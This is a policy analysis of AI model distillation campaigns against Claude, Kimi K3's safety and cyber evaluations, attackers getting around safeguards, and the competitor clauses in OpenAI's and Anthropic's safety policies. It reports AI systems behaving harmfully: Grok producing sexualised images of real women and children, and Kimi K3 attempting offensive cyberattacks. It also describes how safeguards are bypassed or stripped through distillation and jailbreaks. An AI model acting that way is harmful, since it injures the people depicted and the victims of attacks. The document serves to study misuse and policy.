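The scale and sophistication of the campaigns don't establish the agencies' conclusion that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. A company might collect a hundred million answers that mostly add nothing to what its model can already do, while a hundred thousand well-chosen ones could improve it a great deal.

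An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It kept at least some of them for training, but Anthropic doesn't know how many. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Developers also used Claude to grade their own models' answers and to write software for their research, which could improve a model without copying Claude's answers.

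The counts can also be too low. Some resellers save the conversations that pass through them and sell the records to developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records, so its training data included exchanges that Anthropic had logged as other people's. MiniMax allegedly ran its own resale service through a shell company.

Sokhansanj pointed out in July that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers, even though Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges by it, far fewer than by Moonshot or MiniMax. If copying decided which developers were strongest, DeepSeek should have been behind those two. The September report weakens this example because it shows that DeepSeek sent more requests every day in July than in the entire earlier count. But that traffic can't explain the strong models DeepSeek already had before July. Sokhansanj also wrote that there was no evidence of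 distillers obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic has since reported that several did.

### Where Kimi K3's abilities came from

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. TechInformed reports that it has since published the weights. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. But Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's apology over Fable 5's safeguards on 11 June, so Moonshot could have begun collecting the model's answers about five weeks before K3's launch. A developer can also add copied answers in the last stages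 of training, which take much less time than building the underlying model. Still, the short interval limits what Fable 5 could have contributed, because Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model of this size before Fable 5 was available to anyone outside Anthropic and its partners.

Anthropic's threat report offers little support for the Fable 5 claim. It says that Moonshot forwarded the vast majority of its requests to Claude Opus, a less capable line of models. It also says that only one of the distillation cases involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable it describes to Z.AI.

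There are other signs that Moonshot used Claude's outputs. In January, users noticed that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. However, the model could also have learned this from conversations with Claude posted online. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it. He points out that K3 falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models on a preliminary index of general capability, and that its size alone might account for its performance.

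The trend is good evidence that Fable 5 did not give K3 a sudden boost, but weak evidence about the effect of distillation in general. If Chinese developers have been copying US models since 2024, the trend already includes that effect.

### Kimi K3's safeguards

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but reported no test of this. The best independent evidence about one of the models concerned comes from two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

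The evaluators also measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks, using two tests. In the first, a model must turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In the second, it must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average score of the leading US models on the first test.

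| | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once someone had given it access to their networks. The simulation had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

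The testers had switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure what the models could do at full ability, but attackers using the public versions would face those safeguards. K3 could therefore be more useful to some attackers than a much more capable model that blocks them. The assessment was preliminary, though, and covered only cyberattacks.

On other subjects the evidence is thinner and more favourable to Moonshot. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, ran the published weights on another company's servers, without Moonshot's filter. The model refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones. A standard set of jailbreaks succeeded about as rarely as on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one test, the filter on the version that Moonshot hosts blocked most of the harmless requests.

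Agarwal did the audit alone and published it himself, and some figures in the appendix don't match those in the main text. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how well K3's safeguards work, but it does suggest that K3 had some. Moonshot appears to have trained the model to refuse many openly harmful requests, but not requests to carry out cyberattacks, and to have put a filter around its hosted version. People who download the weights get K3's knowledge of hazardous biology without the filter. K3 answered 89% of a set of questions on that subject correctly.

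### What copying caused and what the developer chose

K3's willingness to attack computer networks might result from distillation or from a decision by Moonshot. Distillation weakened refusals in some experiments and may have done so in K3, but nobody has tested this. Moonshot would have had to build its own filters and account checks even if it had trained K3 entirely on its own data.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never refused the cybersecurity tasks in OpenAI's own tests, and nobody has accused OpenAI of copying it from a competitor. A model can therefore lack safeguards against cyberattacks without any illicit distillation. Anthropic accuses Z.AI of copying the cyber abilities of US models before releasing GLM-5.3, yet Z.AI released that model cautiously, in stages. Anthropic still considers the precautions of developers like Z.AI too weak for their models' abilities.

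An example with invented numbers shows how the two causes combine. Suppose a developer's model would score 6 for ability at dangerous tasks from the developer's own work alone, and 8 with copied data. Suppose also that it answers 90% of dangerous requests without safeguards and 10% with them. The help available to an attacker is the model's ability multiplied by the share of requests it answers, the same calculation Dombrowski and colleagues used.

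| | Without copied data | With copied data |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Safeguards | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Copying adds 1.8 if the developer has no safeguards but only 0.2 if it has them. Adding safeguards to the copied model would remove 6.4 of its 7.2, so in this example the developer's choice about safeguards matters much more than the copying. If copying had instead raised the ability score from 1 to 8, it would have added 6.3 to the unprotected model, and the two would matter about equally.

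Publishing a model's weights lets skilled users remove its safeguards, and AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. For a copied model with dangerous abilities, the decision to publish the weights may therefore matter more than the safeguards the developer trained into it.

### How abilities escape a protected model

A permissive release can make other developers' safeguards less useful. Through distillation, a protected model's answers can also improve a less protected model, and the better the protected model is, the greater the improvement can be. The careful developer pays for the research, and its competitor may then offer some of the same abilities to people the careful developer would have refused.

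Refusing dangerous requests doesn't fully prevent distillation from passing on harmful abilities. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that training on harmless answers can make a student model more capable of harm. Anthropic says its own research found the same in biology and cybersecurity, even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, and the finding supports its case against distillers, so the independent experiment is stronger evidence.

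Filters may still keep some specialised skills from being copied. The Decoder suggests that K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks because Anthropic's filters kept advanced attack methods out of the answers Moonshot collected. This is plausible but untested. GLM-5.2 did even worse on the same tests, and both models may simply be less capable than the leading US ones at very hard tasks.

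Z.AI's behaviour is more direct evidence that safeguards on the model being copied have some effect. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities and gave up because the cyber safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to another US company's leading model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. They chose these two models because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

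Protection against copying is therefore also partly a weakest-link good. Fable 5's safeguards protected that model, but Z.AI could still collect similar abilities elsewhere, including with help from one of Anthropic's older models. This route stays open if a developer strengthens only its newest model, or if only one company in the industry strengthens its defences.

The October defences have the same limitation, since they protect only Claude. They also can't recover data that distillers already have. Even on Claude, a 90% cut would leave distillers with ten times as much data as a 99% cut, and the true figure could be anywhere in that range. If the cut applied equally to all exchanges, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges in three months. The higher figure is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic says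 that in its own research, distillation produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It can count only the extraction it detects, so undetected extraction would make the defences look more successful than they were.

The campaigns and the defences against them also harm or inconvenience other people. Distillers' suppliers used stolen credit cards and real customers' stolen access credentials. Users with suspicious accounts may have to prove their identity, and Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. If the false-alarm rate of up to 0.1% applies to requests, the defences could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. Moonshot and DeepSeek also compromised their customers' privacy by forwarding customer requests to Claude, including some that contained passwords and internal company documents.

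### Measuring how much copying contributes

Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models could provide the same help. Anthropic could make such a study much more realistic by supplying its recorded exchanges, with customers' personal details removed.

CAISI could then train three copies of one open-weight model: one with no additional data, one on the harvested exchanges, and one on the same number of answers from an open-weight teacher. Suppose they scored 40, 60 and 52 respectively on a test of dangerous abilities. Training on Claude's answers would have raised the score by 20 points, but training on a public model's answers would have raised it by 12, so access to Claude would account for only 8. Repeating the training with 10% and 1% of the exchanges would show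 whether the October defences leave distillers with too little data to be useful.

The same copies could help distinguish safeguards lost in distillation from safeguards the developer never added. Testers would measure how often each copy refused dangerous requests immediately after distillation, then give all of them the same safety training and measure again. If the copy trained on Claude's answers refused less often than the others at first but as often afterwards, its developer could have repaired the damage from distillation. If it still refused less often, copying itself would be more to blame.

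These experiments would not reveal what Moonshot or Alibaba did with the data, which only their training records could show. The October defences allow a rough outside check. According to Clark, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If distillation is as important as the US agencies claim, that lag should grow again once developers lose most of their access to Claude's reasoning. If it stayed the same, that would count against the agencies' claim, unless the developers had stored enough data beforehand or, like Z.AI, had moved to another company's model.

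## Observed misuse: whether attackers move to less protected models

Copying can give a less protected model some of a protected model's abilities, but this increases harm only if people use the copy for attacks they could not otherwise have carried out. Attackers can see refusals, and the car-tracker studies suggest that visible protection sends some offenders elsewhere. Most of the hackers in recent AI threat reports kept using protected models and got around the safeguards, but people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open-weight models.

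### An operation that went ahead after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case of someone carrying on after a refusal. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The campaign was part of a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, which involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and mostly Chinese AI models running on the organisation's own computers.

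The refusal may have changed very little, although this looks like displacement. The organisation had hundreds of staff and had run many earlier operations, so it could have planned the campaign without AI. OpenAI learned what happened only because the user returned to ChatGPT to edit the reports. If the user had edited them on a local model, OpenAI would have recorded only a refusal, and the case would have looked like a success.

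### Hackers who kept using protected models

In 2026 the security company CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that had left the servers behind their AI systems open to anyone on the internet, so it could see which models they used. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. All four got around the models' safeguards, and one compromised at least 15 organisations.

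CrowdStrike's evidence is unusually useful because it doesn't depend on a developer's logs, so it could reveal attackers' use of open-weight models as well as hosted ones. But it covers only four groups, and hackers careless enough to expose their own servers may not be typical.

Other attackers have also used hosted models. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They could have downloaded an open-weight model for free, so they presumably found the hosted one better or more convenient.

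Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may have avoided the models with the strongest safeguards and used Anthropic's other models instead. But limited access could also explain the difference, because the public could use Fable only in the last few months of that period and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. Anthropic's report covers the most notable cases, not typical ones, so it can't show how misuse is divided between models.

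In *The Agentic Era Arrives*, the security company Check Point reports that criminals discuss how strict different providers are and how to avoid losing their accounts, but have not abandoned commercial models. They also complain that keeping a bypass working has become more expensive. Some people with local models have offered to produce forbidden material for others, though earlier services of this kind largely failed to deliver what they promised.

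According to the security company Transmit Security, Google found that some of those services, sold to criminals as private, custom-built models, were commercial AI services under another name. A buyer may therefore still be using a protected model without knowing it.

The more AI helps attackers, the harder they are likely to look for another model when one refuses them. *Evolution not revolution* quotes Michael Flossman, who leads threat intelligence engineering at OpenAI, telling reporters that the cases his team disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities". An attacker who gains only a little time has little reason to look for another model. Anthropic now describes individuals running campaigns against many victims that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. If that is typical, attackers lose much more from a refusal than they used to, and more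 of them should move to other models.

### Why the records miss downloaded models

OpenAI and Anthropic can search their logs for misuse, but nobody can search the logs of a model running on a criminal's own computer. Their reports would therefore mostly cover misuse of hosted models even if most criminals used downloaded ones.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 operations with hosted models and 900 with downloaded ones. If investigators discover half of the hosted cases but only 2% of the downloaded ones, they will know of 50 hosted cases and 18 downloaded ones. Hosted models would make up 74% of known cases but only 10% of all cases. Displacement makes this problem worse, because each offender who moves to a downloaded model probably disappears from the records.

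Researchers can partly avoid this bias by collecting evidence from the attackers' side, as CrowdStrike did. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses requests that Cisco's security researchers recovered from attackers' machines. But the study covers cloud-based AI, so it has the same gap for a different reason.

Other sources show that attackers use open-weight models, but not why. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state use DeepSeek and have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. They may have chosen DeepSeek because other models refused them, but they also have good reason to keep their plans off an American company's servers. Factors other than AI could have contributed to the increase in attacks.

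In its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, the security company Flashpoint counted more than 22 million posts about using AI for crime in the first half of 2026 and found that criminals now have easy access to open-source AI. The count measures interest and advertising, and one seller can post the same offer thousands of times. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are.

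### Modified models and abuse images

People openly share altered models on the same sites as ordinary ones. Casper reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a search of Hugging Face finds about 7,000 open models that people have retrained to remove their safeguards. These are a small share of the more than two million public models on the site by 2025, and we can't tell from the count who uses them. Many could be near-copies that nobody downloads. Some users also have legitimate reasons, such as analysing an attack that an ordinary model refuses to discuss.

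*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted downloads for a narrower group, the variants of image models that people had trained to reproduce a particular person's appearance. It found almost 35,000 of these variants, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Of these variants, 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from international celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

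Many of the variants showed signs of being intended for sexual images, but the researchers counted downloads, not images. Someone might download a variant and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. The people in those pictures don't benefit from the model and usually have no way of knowing it exists.

The clearest sign that offenders prefer unmonitored models comes from evidence on child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, has observed that offenders still favour open models because they can use them offline on their own devices. This finding, which Casper quotes, concerns monitoring as well as refusals, since an open-weight image model that refused most such requests might still attract offenders who could try repeatedly without anyone noticing. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child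 sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, although better video models probably account for much of the increase.

These offenders may differ from the hackers because the two groups need different levels of capability. Open-weight models have been good enough at making realistic images for years and can run on a home computer, so these offenders would gain little from a protected model. A hacker attacking a well-defended company gains more from using the best model available and may prefer to spend time getting around its safeguards. If so, hackers will have less reason to stay with protected models as open-weight ones improve.

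### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or barely clothed. Grok posted the results publicly, often underneath the original photograph.

In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, and the estimate for children rests on roughly 100 images. The *New York Times* gave a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The center did not examine the prompts, so its total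 includes some images that the person shown may have wanted.

Most of the harm fell on people who had not asked Grok for anything, so they could not protect themselves by choosing a chatbot with stronger safeguards. A woman could find an altered picture of herself under a photograph that a friend had posted on X, whether or not she had an account there.

Grok also shows that a permissive release can do harm even when an equivalent tool already exists. Anyone determined to make such images could already have used an open-weight model, but they would have had to find one and learn to run it. With Grok, people only had to send a short message on a site they already used. Many of those who did would probably never have looked for a specialised tool. They resemble the opportunists in Commey's model, who have no other source of help.

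There is little sign that other developers lowered their safeguards to match xAI's. On 9 January xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, and the following week X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with pictures of themselves and colleagues, and often told it that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. Reuters had no earlier results for comparison, so those companies might have weakened their safeguards slightly, but they had clearly not lowered them to Grok's level.

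Less is known about where Grok's users went after the restrictions, because the estimates counted Grok's images and did not track use of other services. The Internet Watch Foundation did find one dark web forum user who had apparently made sexualised images of girls with Grok, then used another company's AI tool to turn them into much more serious abuse material. In that case the permissive model was used to supplement another tool, and a count that assigned each crime to a single model would miss this.

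### How many months of protection safeguards buy

The capability lag is the time between a protected model gaining an ability and an open-weight model gaining it too. During that time, an attacker who wants the ability has to get past the protected model's safeguards or do without. Afterwards, the attacker can download the open-weight model, and a skilled person can remove its refusals.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, describes open-weight models' lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the leading closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar help without the safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides US government estimates for one open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined score for cyber ability from the research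 organisation Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares general ability by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
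| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 |

The two AISI figures come from different tests. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each need a particular skill, and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the seven-month result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

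It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking steadily. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one general index and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. The lag was also sometimes shorter in the past. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3.

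Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. That was about three weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences against distillation, so the 64-day gap can't show whether those defences work.

The value of the lag depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose they need nine months after a new attack ability first appears to repair the systems it threatens. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, attackers can use the ability without safeguards for three months before the repairs are finished. If the lag falls to three months, they can do so for six. The exposure doubles even though the protected model's safeguards are as strong as before. If defenders needed only three months, either lag would be long enough.

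A single release is responsible only for the time it cuts from the lag. By Raschka's figures, the best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so without any Chinese releases the lag might be closer to six months than three. But if two Chinese companies had published equally capable models a week apart, withholding either one would have gained defenders a week at most.

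The lag measures ability, not safeguards, so how well the open-weight models are protected also matters. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber and biology tasks it was given. The results are compatible, because CAISI wrote its questions to have an obviously harmful purpose. They suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals would stop clumsy requests but not much real offensive work.

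Price could also draw attackers to open-weight models, whatever their safeguards. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If criminals move to DeepSeek over the next year, researchers will have to work out how many moved to avoid refusals rather than to save money, because only those criminals were displaced by safeguards.

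### Predicted and observed damage

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited who could use it. Some commentators warned of disaster if criminals obtained something similar. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, later argued that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its release, little had visibly changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April.

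A few weeks later, there was a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but is nervous about it and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word. He expects a difficult and expensive period of repairs, and sees the strain on security teams as a sign that people are responding.

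October's events can't settle the argument. A surge of disclosures may mean defenders are working faster, since a disclosed flaw is one that somebody has found and reported. The disclosures also don't show whether people found the flaws with open or closed models. A month is a short time to judge a release, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims may discover a break-in only months later.

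Epoch AI tested more directly what GLM-5.3 makes possible. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. Epoch's researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a harmful web page. But the test shows that a criminal no longer needs a protected model to build this kind of attack.

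### Benefits of open weights

Defenders also gain from models that nobody can monitor or withdraw. Hugging Face finished analysing its July break-in with an open-weight model after commercial ones refused. A hospital or bank can use such a model without sending confidential records to another company. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's view that publishing security tools has generally helped defenders more than attackers, who often obtain such tools anyway. That experience is encouraging, but older security tools each did only one job and needed an expert user, whereas a capable model can supply some of the expertise.

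Much safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who can only send a model questions can't examine its internal workings or test whether further training removes its safeguards. Without open models, outsiders could not have done O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering or most of the experiments on hidden traits. AISI uses open weights in some of its research.

Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that users should be able to inspect a model before relying on it and adapt it to local needs. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. A company can also keep using an open-weight model for as long as it likes, while the provider of a hosted model may change or retire it.

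The difference is greatest in poorer countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI uses. A country without such chips can't train a leading model but may be able to run a small open one on ordinary servers.

Gomes also argues that restrictions could themselves cause displacement. If governments restricted open weights without offering an alternative, people might turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial copies, which are harder to supervise. His evidence is mostly indirect and includes a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. Those employees were probably trying to finish their work, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how criminals would respond to a ban.

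### Weighing benefits against harms

So far, attempts to weigh these benefits against the harms have been arguments about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Frontiers proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting one only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This protects known benefits from speculative fears. But evidence about downloaded models is especially hard to collect, so the rule could also allow a harmful release because nobody could observe the harm.

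Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting rather than campaigning for a ban, even though its author doubts that open weights can last. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open weights, so he thinks a campaign would use up a great deal of political goodwill and probably fail. He also expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so governments would react to the first serious incidents long before the worst became possible.

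He acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. Waiting also works less well for open-weight models than for most technologies, because if a government banned a model after a first disaster, the people most likely to cause a second could already have a copy.

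## Company safety policies that depend on competitors

Once a permissive model is on thousands of private computers, other developers have to decide whether refusing the same requests still protects anyone. Some partly answer this in their safety policies, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. These policies are the most direct evidence of how one developer's weak safeguards could lead another to weaken its own, although a policy that allows a company to do this doesn't show that it has.

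### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas, each with two capability thresholds: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

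The framework's section on marginal risk deals with competitors. Another developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. This could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

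- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Under the clause in OpenAI's safety policy, a rival's careless release of a cyberattack model would not justify weakening OpenAI's safeguards in biology. The clause also applies when a rival has developed a dangerous system but not released it, although OpenAI's announcement mentions only releases. Criminals can't use an unreleased model unless somebody steals it, so refusals by OpenAI's models would still protect people from most criminals.

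OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, and the conditions do not require an outsider to confirm them. They also do not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves, although a company that hosts its own model could do this within a week.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards for a release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well other companies protect similarly dangerous models. The three conditions don't apply to this step. If a rival had released an unprotected model in the spring, the group could judge a weaker filter sufficient for OpenAI's autumn model. OpenAI might not consider this an adjustment it had to acknowledge, and outsiders would have to infer the rival's influence from OpenAI's published reasons for the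 release.

A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, may limit how far the company could loosen its safeguards in response to competitors. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and has no clause about competitors. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. One of the risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release doesn't change the comparison. However, OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and lists "insights from other deployed models" among the things it considers.

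### Anthropic's new approach

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter at first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

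In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy as version 3.0. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a bad result for everyone. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers "would set the pace". The developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe than if that developer had continued.

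This argument depends on how rivals respond to a pause. If they carry on as before, the careful developer gives up its influence for little benefit. If they feel less pressure and slow down too, as in the economic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the pause does more good than Anthropic's argument allows for.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it also gave reasons for the rewrite other than competitors. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results after more powerful models had already become available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. And some of the protections in the old policy might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, even if every competitor were careful. Anthropic cites a report by the research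 organisation RAND, which found that meeting RAND's highest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Three of the four capabilities the policy covers appear here in shortened form.

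| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on the worst threats | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded groups |
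| Automating AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a similar argument that also covers states and malicious employees |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first capability on its own, but says it can't guarantee the safety of AI as advanced as the third. The first row also sets a minimum level of protection for Anthropic that doesn't depend on competitors, which OpenAI's clause lacks. The rewrite therefore removed a promise about how Anthropic would protect future models, but the company planned to keep or improve its existing safeguards.

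### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy adds three commitments that do depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI were progressing at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

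| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it can |
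| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

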